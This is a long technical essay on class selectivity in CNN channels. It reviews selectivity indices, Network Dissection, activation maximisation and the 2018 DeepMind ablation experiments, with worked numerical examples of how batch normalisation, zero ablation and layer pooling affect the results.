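Even with that meaning, 99% is slightly too high. If the better unit detected every butterfly, an informedness of 0.91 would allow at most about 64,800 false alarms, or 98.1% of the images above the threshold. The same calculation gives at most 98.7% for unit 1199, whose recall can't exceed 0.94 because of the 72 zeros. This doesn't change the argument much, since at 98% there would still be about fifty other images for every butterfly.

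Most of this imbalance arises because only one image in 581 is a butterfly. Suppose 95% of butterfly images and 4% of all others activate a unit above its threshold, for an informedness of 0.91. That gives 1,179 hits and 28,812 false alarms, so 96% of the images above the threshold are not butterflies. If the test set had 1,241 butterflies and only 1,241 other images, the same threshold would produce about 50 false alarms, and 96% of the images above it would be butterflies.

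Informedness also favours low thresholds when the class is rare. Detecting one more butterfly raises recall by 1/1,241, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by only 1/720,295. Lowering the threshold to include another butterfly therefore improves the score if it adds fewer than 580 false alarms. This partly explains the large number of false alarms at the best threshold.

Recall at perfect precision is strict in the opposite way, because a single image from another class can reduce it to near zero. The unit with the highest score, 0.08, is in fc7 and has an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. At least one non-butterfly image activates it more strongly than 92% of the butterfly images do, but a single mislabelled photograph could cause that. Gale and colleagues therefore also measured recall at 95% precision, which tolerates some errors, and found a similar pattern.

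They accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they suggest is a threshold that most images in the class exceed and at which hits outnumber false alarms. I think this is a better test than either extreme, but it requires the precision at a recall of one half, which they don't include in their comparison of measures.

They also checked units that other researchers had identified as bus detectors using Network Dissection. This method compares a channel's activation map with pixel labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Its score is the number of pixels in both the active and labelled regions, divided by the number in either, and a channel counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04. The best bus channel in VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained here on Places365, scored 0.15. On 100,000 ImageNet images, 300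 of them from the three bus classes, its mean activation was 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for the rest, giving an index of 0.82. Buses made up 53 of its top 100 images, which is below the 0.75 criterion but 177 times the share expected by chance. The best bus channel in a version of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) trained on ImageNet had no buses in its top 100, although its mean activation for buses was about three times that for other images.

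### What people saw in generated images

Activation maximisation is another way to find out what a unit prefers. It searches for an artificial image that makes the unit as active as possible. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to keep the images realistic and made 100 for each unit. Five or six volunteers looked at each panel of 100, judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did.

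| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, name matches most active image | Of these, name matches top class by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output (fc8) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

For one conv5 channel, everyone saw dogs. The real image that activated it most was a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". The 0% for conv5 is based on only about 11 channels (4.3% of 256).

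Hidden units with low scores may still be interpretable. Volunteers were instructed to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a clear stripe detector would count as a failure. The method also misses objects in the output layer. Each unit there is trained to represent one class, yet about 40% of them failed to reach 80% agreement that an object was present.

### A channel can be useful without being a detector

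AlexNet classified all 721,536 images correctly using units that Gale and colleagues reject as detectors. It can do this because later layers combine many activations. The hypothetical butterfly unit exceeds its threshold for 95% of butterflies and 4% of other images. The odds that a random image shows a butterfly are 1 to 580. If the unit is above its threshold, the odds improve by a factor of 0.95/0.04, or about 24, to 1 to 24. A second such unit above its threshold brings them to about even, and a third to 23 to 1, a probability of 96%. This assumes the units make their errors independently. Real units share inputs and often make the same mistakes, so it would take more of them.

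The next layer receives the size of the activation, not just whether it exceeds a threshold. An image that produces one of unit 1199's top 60 activations almost certainly shows a butterfly, while a weak activation is only slight evidence of one. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the unit responds to some feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes. They also cite ablation results in which removing selective units mostly impaired classification of the classes those units preferred.

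Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared selectivity scores directly with ablation damage. They used a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects, and looked for channels that prefer faces using four criteria:

- an index above 0.3, close to a response twice as strong to faces as to other images;
- a d′ above 0.65, where d′ is the difference between the two means measured in standard deviations;
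- a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the activations;
- a set of t-tests, which a unit passes only if it prefers faces to each of the other categories separately.

The selectivity index and d′ can rank two channels in opposite order. A channel with a mean response of 2 to faces and 1 to everything else, and a standard deviation of 4, has an index of 0.33 but a d′ of only 0.25. A channel with means of 11 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1 has an index of only 0.05 but a d′ of 1.

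Among single units (individual positions in the maps), the index classified up to 20% as face-selective, while the other criteria classified at most 3%. Among whole channels, d′ classified the most, up to 35%. Averaging each map gave fewer selective channels than taking its maximum or L2 norm. In the last convolutional layer, the index correlated most strongly with the ranking by ablation damage, but the correlation was only −0.29 (the negative sign may just reflect the direction of the ranking). Selectivity scores were therefore a poor guide to which channels the network relied on for faces.

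Nevertheless, the four criteria gave about the same accuracy when Lado and Dobs selected 96 channels by each one and trained a simple classifier on those channels' activations to tell 100 people apart. They interpret this as evidence that the criteria capture similar information. It could also mean that almost any 96 of the layer's 512 channels would give similar accuracy. A comparison with randomly chosen channels would test this.

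### What a low score can mean

A low index means that no class stands out much from the average of the others. The channel may still respond systematically and be useful to the network. At least four kinds of channel can score low, and telling them apart requires measurements other than class means.

A dead channel, which gets an index of 0 by convention, is the easiest to identify because its maximum activation over a large set of images is zero. A channel that responds equally to every class also has an index of 0, but it has plenty of activity.

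Other channels respond to an edge or texture that appears in every class. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes early channels that are Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles and positions. Such a channel may be extremely selective for orientation but not at all for class, since photographs of buses and butterflies both contain vertical edges. An experimenter can test for orientation selectivity by showing the network artificial gratings or lines at every angle and plotting the response, and can test for texture selectivity using the texture labels from Network Dissection.

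A channel can also respond to a part that many classes share. *Feature Visualization* shows channels for dog eyes partway through InceptionV1 and many wheel detectors two layers later. If a channel responded equally to the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 and not at all to the four vehicle classes, its index would be only 0.29, even though it separated animals from vehicles perfectly. Recomputing the score with labels for animals or for the part would reveal this selectivity. Network Dissection does something similar with pixel-level labels, and can show whether the channel is active at the eyes or elsewhere in pictures of animals.

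The hardest case is a channel that responds to several unrelated features, which researchers call polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this problem well known through its study of InceptionV1. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) also uses, is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a channel can score low if its features are spread over many classes, but it can also score high. On CIFAR-10, a channel that responded equally to cats and automobiles and to nothing else would have an index of 0.80. The class means also don't show whether the preferred classes have anything in common. A channel that responded equally to six classes and to nothing else would have an index of 0.29, whether the six were all animals or a mixture of animals and vehicles.

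To tell one shared feature from several unrelated ones, an experimenter has to find out what in each image activates the channel. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to both cats and cars because they share a V shape, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A direct test would show the network the V shape alone, then cat faces and car fronts with the V removed. If the V accounts for both responses, the neuron detects one feature that occurs in two kinds of object.

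Another approach uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies them to InceptionV1's early layers and finds detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covers. The test again uses artificial curves, so one can compare a learned feature's response with a neuron's on the same images.

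The wider debate in 2026 over whether single neurons carry one meaning mostly concerns language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Neither estimate covers the channels of AlexNet or a ResNet. For vision, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) covers transformers, a newer type of network, with up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, neurons with close counterparts in independently trained models became more selective but made up a smaller share of all neurons, and the rest remained less selective.

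## How selectivity changes with depth, architecture and training objective

In trained image classifiers, channels near the output usually have a higher selectivity index than channels near the image. Morcos and colleagues found that the index rose with depth in both the 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. The averages that Gale and colleagues reported for AlexNet fit this pattern.

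### The profile inside a ResNet-50

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that the rise is less regular at a finer scale. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet and computed the index on the 50,000 validation images. A ResNet-50 has an initial convolution followed by four modules, which they number 4 to 7. Each module is a chain of blocks, and each block has a few convolutions and a shortcut around them. The index rises in every module at the start of training and soon falls again in modules 4 to 6, but it stays high in module 7. The table gives the trend within each module of the trained networks, with the usual feature map sizes for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

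| Module | Blocks | Channels per block output | Map size | Index from first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | Falls |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | Roughly flat |
| 6 | 6 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | Rises |
| 7 | 3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | Rises |

Blocks in the same module have the same number of output channels and the same map size, so neither can explain the rise in modules 6 and 7. The fall in module 4, which Ranadive and colleagues don't explain, shows that extra depth doesn't always raise the index. The early blocks may mostly add activity that all classes share, such as responses to edges. The shortcuts carry this activity forward, and adding the same amount to every class mean lowers the index. Comparing the average activation of the three blocks would be a simple way to test this.

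### Labelled concepts and heat maps

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored channels at every intermediate convolutional layer by comparing their activation maps with pixel labels, which gives a depth profile that doesn't depend on the network's classes. Morcos and colleagues report that these scores also increase with depth, and they consider this consistent with their own result. The two measures could have shown different trends, since a texture detector can match its label very well and still have a low selectivity index.

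Bau and colleagues also found that networks with more concept-selective channels did better on a dataset of human actions. Morcos and colleagues object that this compares absolute numbers across networks of different sizes. If a fifth of the channels in every layer were concept-selective, a layer of 64 channels would have about 13 and a layer of 512 about 102. A larger network would then have more concept-selective channels, and its size might also explain its better performance.

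Heat maps of individual channels show the same change without a selectivity index. *ChannelExplorer* can display them for any layer, and by default it lists first the channels whose responses differ most between classes. In the last convolutional stage of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, the top two rows have dark stripes only for tiger sharks. The tool also revealed photographs of tigers that ImageNet labels as "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. The tiger and domestic cat images form separate clusters in the last three stages, and channels that respond to just one group become noticeable only near the end of the network.

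These displays cover few images, and one has only 25, five from each of five classes. If 2,048 channels each fired at random for a fifth of all images, about three of them would fire for all five images of some class. Such a channel would probably also fire for about four of the other 20 images, so a stripe that appears in only one class is better evidence of selectivity. Even then, the channel might respond to many of the 995 classes not in the display.

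### Why deeper channels should be more selective

One reason class selectivity increases with depth is that deeper channels respond to larger areas of the image. The receptive field of a position in a channel's map is the part of the image that can affect its value. In VGG-M, the network that Rafegas and colleagues studied, receptive fields are 7 pixels wide in the first convolutional layer and 27, 75, 107 and 139 in the next four. A 7-pixel window can contain an edge or a patch of colour, but rarely enough to identify a class.

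With 3 × 3 filters, each layer widens the receptive field by twice the product of all earlier strides. In the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, the receptive fields are therefore 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 19, 27, 35, 43, 59 and 75 pixels wide. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so from the eighth layer onwards a position near the centre can respond to the whole image.

Another reason is that deeper layers are closer to a linear classifier. The last layer of a ResNet can only add up channel averages with fixed weights, so the layers before it have to make the classes linearly separable. Morcos and colleagues cite Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio (2016), who found that linear classifiers recover the class more easily from deeper layers. But that result is about whole layers, and a layer can separate classes linearly even if none of its channels is very selective. For example, four on-off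 channels have 16 possible patterns, so ten classes can each have a different pattern, with every channel on for exactly five classes. A linear classifier could then identify all ten classes, although each channel has a selectivity index of only 0.38.

The output layer is a third influence. Each of its units must respond to one class, and training can achieve this in a simple way by making the channels just before it favour particular classes. Ranadive and colleagues say that layers near the end need to be class-selective for good performance, but describe this as an intuition. The four-channel example shows that this selectivity isn't logically necessary.

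### Training without labels

Training the same architecture with different objectives can separate these influences. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* compares two ResNet9s, each with eight convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One learned from labels, and the other used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of an image and different outputs for different images. To make the comparison fair, the researchers stopped the supervised training once the supervised network's accuracy was close to that of a linear classifier trained on the SimCLR network's output.

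The selectivity index, computed on 10,000 training images (100 per class) and called ClassMem, increased strongly in the deeper layers of the supervised network but only slightly in those of the SimCLR one. Since both networks have the same receptive fields, the wider receptive fields in deeper layers can't alone explain the steep rise. Training on labels seems to account for most of it, at least in this small network.

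The researchers also measured whether channels memorise individual images, using a score called UnitMem that applies the formula of the selectivity index to images instead of classes. UnitMem averages a channel's response to each image over altered copies of that image, then compares the largest of these averages with the mean of the others. Most channels in the SimCLR network had a higher UnitMem than ClassMem at every depth, while most channels in the later layers of the supervised network had a higher ClassMem than UnitMem. The researchers concluded that self-supervised channels tend to memorise images and supervised channels tend to memorise classes.

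A high UnitMem score is weak evidence of memorisation by itself. A channel that detects lighthouses would score high on a set of images with only one lighthouse, whether or not the network had trained on that image. Comparing training images with similar unseen ones would address this. The researchers did show that the score responds to memorisation. It rose when they trained a single channel further on one image, and it fell on average when they trained a vision transformer with differential privacy, which limits how much any one image can influence the weights.

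Comparing UnitMem with ClassMem is more problematic. A channel's strongest response to one image is always at least as high as its average for the class it responds to most, which pushes UnitMem up. With 100 classes and 10,000 images, a channel with a ClassMem of 0.5 could have a lower UnitMem only if its strongest response were less than about 2% above that class average. At a ClassMem of 0.9, the margin is about 18%, but responses within a class normally vary much more than that. If most late channels really have a higher ClassMem than UnitMem, the two scores are probably calculated from different activations, perhaps because only UnitMem averages over altered copies of each image. That would make it hard to say which kind of memorisation is stronger in a given channel, but it wouldn't affect the comparison of ClassMem between the two networks.

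### What makes layers hard to compare

The index can differ between two layers because of the size of their maps or their level of activity. Map size matters when a channel responds to something small. Suppose that for images of one class, a 16 × 16 map has one activation of 10 and is 0.5 everywhere else, while for other classes the whole map is 0.5. The class means are 0.537 and 0.5, so the index is 0.04. If a pooling layer then takes the maximum of each 4 × 4 window, the new map for the favoured class has one position with 10 and 15 with 0.5. Its mean is now 1.09, and the index rises to 0.37, although the filters have not changed. Average pooling would leave the class means and the index unchanged.

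Channels that rarely respond have a higher selectivity index by chance. The validation set that Ranadive and colleagues used has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. By the approximation used in the earlier table of chance scores, a channel with no class preference would have an index of about 0.19 if its standard deviation equalled its mean, and about 0.31 if its standard deviation were twice its mean. So if deeper channels respond more rarely but more strongly, their index will be higher even if their class preference is no stronger. Shuffling the labels separately for each layer would show how much of the change in the index with depth comes from this chance effect.

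Averaging selectivity over all the channels in a network gives more weight to wide layers. The CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues has 2,816 channels, 1,536 of them in the last three layers. Suppose the average selectivity index is 0.1 in its two 64-channel layers, 0.2 in the three with 128 channels, 0.3 in the three with 256 and 0.5 in the three with 512. The mean is then 0.39 over all channels but 0.29 over layers. Leavitt and Morcos average within each layer first, so that the wide late layers don't dominate.

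Combining layers can also reverse the correlation between selectivity and importance. Suppose three early channels have indices of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4, 5 and 6 points. Three late channels have indices of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0, 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing a more selective channel lowers accuracy more, and the correlation is exactly 1. Across all six channels it is −0.71, because the late channels are more selective but less damaging to remove. This could happen in real networks, since Morcos and colleagues found that removing early channels did more damage than removing late ones in all three kinds of network they tested. Correlations between selectivity and importance should therefore be computed within each layer.

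### Comparing architectures

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended study with the same method, reports that most deep vision networks contain detectors for recognisable concepts, but that how interpretable the channels are varies widely with the architecture and the training set.

Leavitt and Morcos probably provide the cleanest comparison of the selectivity index between architectures. They trained VGG16 and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and found a mean index of 0.35 in VGG16 and 0.22 in ResNet20. A channel with an index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its top class as to the average of the other classes, compared with 1.6 times at 0.22. They suggest that VGG16's higher baseline may explain why it reacted more strongly when they rewarded selectivity during training.

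The two networks had the same classes and test images, and both used batch normalisation, which lowers the index. So VGG16 is probably more selective by this index. The comparison can't show why, because VGG16 has both much wider layers and no shortcuts. Training the same network with and without shortcuts would test whether they contribute to the difference.

The index is harder to interpret across datasets. The mean for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet was 0.35, the same as for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, but the chance level is much higher on Tiny ImageNet, so the two networks aren't necessarily equally selective.

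In *ConvNeXt V2*, Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) adapted ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, for training as a masked autoencoder, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. They also added a layer called global response normalization. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) explains that this layer rescales channels by their relative importance, so that no dead or dominant channel can hold back the network. Woo and colleagues compared the distributions of the class selectivity index in the original ConvNeXt and V2, and concluded that the deeper layers of V2 have more class-generic features, which serve many classes.

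A lower index means that channels favour their top class less, but not necessarily that their features are useful for many classes, since a channel that responds equally to everything also scores low. The new layer can also change the index directly. In a simplified example, a channel's activation is 2 for one class and 1 for the others, and the layer multiplies it by the channel's strength relative to the average channel, which is also 2 for that class and 1 for the others. The activations become 4 and 1, and the index rises from 0.33 to 0.6 without any change in the filter. A fair comparison has to measure both versions at equivalent points. It also has to handle negative values, because ConvNeXt replaces the ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that can go down to about −0.17.

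Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Activation function optimization method*, used the index to examine LSLU, a new activation function that adds up several shifted and scaled copies of a basic function such as the ReLU. The network learns the scales and offsets during training. On CIFAR-100, LSLU raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 78.17% to 80.68% and that of VanillaNet-5, a very shallow network, from 76.98% to 78.65%. In ResNet-18, the researchers used LSLU only in selected layers, because using it everywhere led to a poor fit.

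Feng and colleagues then plotted the distribution of the index in every layer of both networks, with and without LSLU. The curves mostly overlap. They write in the text that LSLU leads to more class-specific features, but in the caption of the same plot they write that it leads to more class-generic ones. The confusion may come partly from treating higher peaks and wider curves as signs of a wider range of selected features. The area under any density curve is 1, so a higher peak in one place means less area elsewhere. The peak's position along the axis shows how selective the channels are. Even a clear shift would be ambiguous, because LSLU's learned offsets can add the same constant to every class mean, which changes the index but not how well the channel separates the classes.

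## Removing single channels: the 2018 DeepMind experiments

A channel's selectivity score can't show whether the network needs that channel. To find out, Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. This test came at the end of a longer set of experiments on why some networks classify new images well while others only memorise their training images. It used the same ablation method as those experiments, which affects how much the selectivity result can show.

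### Shuffled labels and memorisation

Morcos and colleagues used three networks. The smallest was a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, so its units have no maps.

| Network | Dataset | Training | What the cumulative ablations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | MNIST (28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, ten classes) | 640 passes through the data | Units in all layers |
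| 11-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 100 passes | Channels in the last three layers |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 200,000 steps | Channels in the last three layers |

They describe the perceptron as having two hidden layers, although their appendix lists four layer widths (128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 units). For ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five most probable classes.

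To force the networks to memorise, the researchers shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training images. This kept each class the same size but made the shuffled labels unrelated to their images. The researchers measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started close to 100%, because no network can predict random labels for new images. They then removed channels cumulatively, in ten random orders.

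In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. However, a network trained with more shuffled labels sometimes kept its accuracy longer than one trained with fewer.

Morcos and colleagues had expected this result. A network that finds structure in the data can use the same features for many images, while one that memorises has to store something about each image. Memorising therefore uses more of the network's capacity, so removing a random channel is more likely to damage something the network needs. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) gives some support for this explanation, since it found that a memorised example often depends on a small set of neurons spread over several layers. If a network classifies an image correctly only while five particular channels are intact, and a random 20% of its channels are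 removed, the probability that all five survive is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any one of the five were enough, the probability that at least one survives would be 99.97%.

Morcos and colleagues also tested random directions by adding increasing amounts of noise to every channel of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The networks trained on shuffled labels again failed sooner, at lower noise levels. This makes the result more general, but it also allows a simpler interpretation than "reliance on single directions". Memorising networks may be fragile under any disturbance, perhaps because their score for the correct class exceeds the other scores by a smaller margin.

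Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, does not necessarily prevent such fragility. A network with spare capacity can copy information into just enough units to withstand the loss of that fraction. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST perceptrons with dropout fractions of 10, 20 and 30%, and the results fit this idea. The networks lost little accuracy until the ablated fraction exceeded the one used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels.

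### Networks trained on true labels

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst.

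To compare all 200 networks, Morcos and colleagues computed the area under each one's cumulative ablation curve. A large area means that accuracy stays high as channels are removed. The networks formed distinct clusters instead of a smooth trend. Those with larger areas tended to have lower generalisation error, both overall and within clusters. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the clusters may come from the optimiser converging to a few types of solution.

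They then tried using the area to choose between training settings without a separate test set. They trained two networks at each of 96 settings, and the Spearman correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are reversed.) When they drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, that setting had the highest test accuracy in 13% of draws, was among the top five in 83% and was among the top ten in 98%. Picking at random would give 2, 10 and 21%. The chosen setting was on average one percentage point less accurate than the best.

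The area could also help decide when to stop training. For an MNIST perceptron, the area began to fall at about the point where test loss began to diverge from training loss. During the training of a CIFAR-10 network, the area and test loss had a correlation of −0.728.

The correlation of 0.914 doesn't show that reducing a network's reliance on single channels would make it more accurate, because a poor learning rate could cause both the reliance and the low accuracy. A poor learning rate could also lower training accuracy. The ablation curve would then start lower and enclose a smaller area even if the network relied no more on single channels, unless normalising the area corrects for this.

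Some later work supports the idea that networks that tolerate damage generalise better. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) removed individual weights instead of channels. They measured the smallest fraction of weights a network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%, and found that this fraction was highly predictive of generalisation across a large set of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also derived a bound linking this fraction to generalisation, but acknowledge it is too loose to guarantee anything for many large networks.

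*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. None of the eight measures it tested ordered networks well in every setting. In a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, the best measure put 16.2% of pairs in the wrong order. A Spearman correlation of 0.914 corresponds to about 13% if the values are roughly normally distributed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 16.2% is for predicting the gap between training and test error, while the 0.914 is for test accuracy.

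### Selectivity against damage

Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity in networks trained on true labels. They computed each channel's selectivity index, removed that channel alone and recorded the change in test loss. Test loss depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it can change even when the damage is too small to change any answers.

In the MNIST perceptron, the Spearman correlation between the index and the damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units did almost no damage when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a more selective channel tended to do less damage. The 2018 paper gives no single figure for the ImageNet network, but removing selective channels there did no more damage than removing unselective ones. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the similar observation that linear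 probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, pick out highly selective units as the most important, yet removing those units does surprisingly little damage.

Even the correlation of 0.095 could come from dead units, which raise the correlation because they have an index of 0 by convention and removing them does no damage. If 3% of the perceptron's units were dead, and removing any live unit did at least some damage, the correlation would be about 0.09 even with no relation among the live units.

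The correlation of −0.428 combines channels from all 11 layers. Because channels in late layers tend to be more selective but less damaging to remove, combining layers can produce a negative correlation even if there is none within any layer. Amjad and colleagues found this effect in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. When they ranked neurons from all layers together by mutual information and removed the lowest first, performance fell faster than with random removal, because the lowest-ranked neurons were mostly in the first layer, which the second layer depends on. Ranking neurons within each layer reversed the result, and the more informative and class-selective neurons were generally more important. They call the conflict with the 2018 result an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

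This explains only part of the CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each layer, and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relation while later layers showed none. Combining layers can't explain a negative correlation within a single layer. The difference may instead come from batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. In Amjad and colleagues' networks, the positive relation was weak when they trained with batch normalisation.

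The absence of any relation in later layers is also ambiguous, because redundancy could hide one. If two selective channels duplicate each other, removing either one alone does little damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such cases in a small MNIST network, where removing some pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of removing each unit separately. Total test loss can also hide damage to a single class, and Zhou and colleagues based their reply on this point.

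### Mutual information and filter weights

Morcos and colleagues found that mutual information also predicted damage poorly, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

Morcos and colleagues also compared the selectivity index with the L1 norm of a filter's weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. Researchers who shrink networks by removing channels had found that the L1 norm predicts which channels matter, and Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe it as one of the best such predictors. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, it should correlate with the L1 norm. They report no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network, although the plot's caption labels the two panels the other way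 round.

This check is weaker than it looks, because two measures can both predict damage without correlating with each other. If each had a correlation of 0.6 with damage, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.28 to 1.

Batch normalisation adds another problem. If it directly follows the convolution, multiplying all of a filter's weights by ten has almost no effect on the channel's output, because the normalisation divides by a standard deviation that is also ten times as large. The L1 norm can then differ greatly between channels that do the same thing. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018), a thesis, trained single units with very large steps and found that some ended up with large weights although the network hardly needed them. It concludes that choosing units to remove by the size of their weights might be "a very bad idea".

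### How zero ablation could favour unselective channels

Zero ablation removes a channel's average output as well as the differences between its responses to different images. Removing the average may do more damage when the channel is always active, and such channels tend to have a low selectivity index.

For example, suppose channel A outputs 1 for one of ten classes and 0 for the others, while channel B outputs 11 for that class and 10 for the others. Both separate the class by the same amount, but A has an index of 1 and B an index of 0.05. If both feed the next layer with the same weight w, the two kinds of ablation change that layer's input by the following amounts:

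| Ablation | Channel | Change for the favoured class | Change for the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A (index 1) | 1w | 0 |
| Zero | B (index 0.05) | 11w | 10w |
| Mean | A (index 1) | 0.9w | 0.1w |
| Mean | B (index 0.05) | 0.9w | 0.1w |

The mean-ablation rows give only the size of each change, because the change is downward for the favoured class and upward for the others. Mean ablation treats A and B alike, while zero ablation makes B look far more important. If many early channels resemble B, zero ablation alone could make selective channels seem less important in those layers. Repeating the selectivity test with mean ablation would show how much of the −0.428 comes from using zero ablation.

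Morcos and colleagues chose to set ablated channels to zero, rather than to their mean activation, after comparing the two in cumulative ablations of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They computed a separate mean for every position in the map, so a channel set to its mean output the same average map for every input. Because the comparison measured the combined effect of removing many channels, it doesn't show which value is better for a particular channel, especially one that is always active.

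Other researchers have usually preferred replacing a unit's activation with its mean. The thesis on dead units argues that this is better than removing the unit. For language models, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Components in these models add their outputs to a shared stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components unfamiliar inputs.

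*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows when the mean is the best constant. Suppose a unit's activation on image s is a_s, and an experimenter replaces it with a constant c. For small changes, the loss on that image changes by about

g_s · (c − a_s) + ½ · h_s · (c − a_s)²

where g_s is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation, and h_s is its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. If the slope is zero and the curvature is the same positive number for every image, the best c is the mean, and the damage is proportional to the variance of the activation.

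If the slopes are zero but the curvature varies, the best constant is an average that gives more weight to images with higher curvature. In the earlier example, a channel outputs 0 for 95 images and 10 for the other five, so its mean is 0.5. If the curvature is ten times as high for the 95 images, the best constant is about 0.05, which is much closer to zero than to the mean. So zero can be the better choice for a rarely active channel, even if the mean is better for other channels.

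### Batch normalisation lowers the index

Morcos and colleagues also compared four CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation and four trained without it. The networks trained with it were much more robust to cumulative ablation. Their channels had a lower selectivity index but more mutual information with the class.

Subtracting a channel's mean before the ReLU can produce this combination. Suppose a channel's value before the ReLU is always 1 for one class, −1 for four classes and −3 for the other five. Without batch normalisation, the ReLU turns the negative values into zero. The channel then responds only to the first class, so its index is 1 and its mutual information is 0.47 bits.

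The mean over the ten classes is −1.8. Subtracting it changes the values to 2.8, 0.8 and −1.2, and the ReLU then leaves 2.8, 0.8 and 0. The index falls to 0.77, but the output now separates three groups of classes instead of two, so the mutual information rises to 1.36 bits. Dividing by the standard deviation changes neither result. The learned shift could undo the effect, but standard implementations initialize it to zero.

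Morcos and colleagues note that their networks without batch normalisation had dead channels as well as many highly selective ones. A dead channel scores 0 on both measures, so leaving dead channels out of the comparison would raise these networks' averages on both. This would widen the gap in selectivity and narrow the gap in mutual information.

A network may be more robust to the removal of channels if more of them carry information about each class. But batch normalisation also changes how a network trains, so this comparison can't show that lower selectivity made the networks more robust.

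### Unimportant or harmful?

Morcos and colleagues concluded from these results that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance. They also suggested that highly selective units may harm the network, but said testing this would take further work.

The correlations can't show that selective channels harm the network. Suppose five channels have indices of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and removing them one at a time raises the test loss by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, respectively. The correlation is −1, yet every channel helps the network. Removing a harmful channel from the trained network should lower the test loss, so the number of selective channels for which this happens would be more relevant than the correlation.

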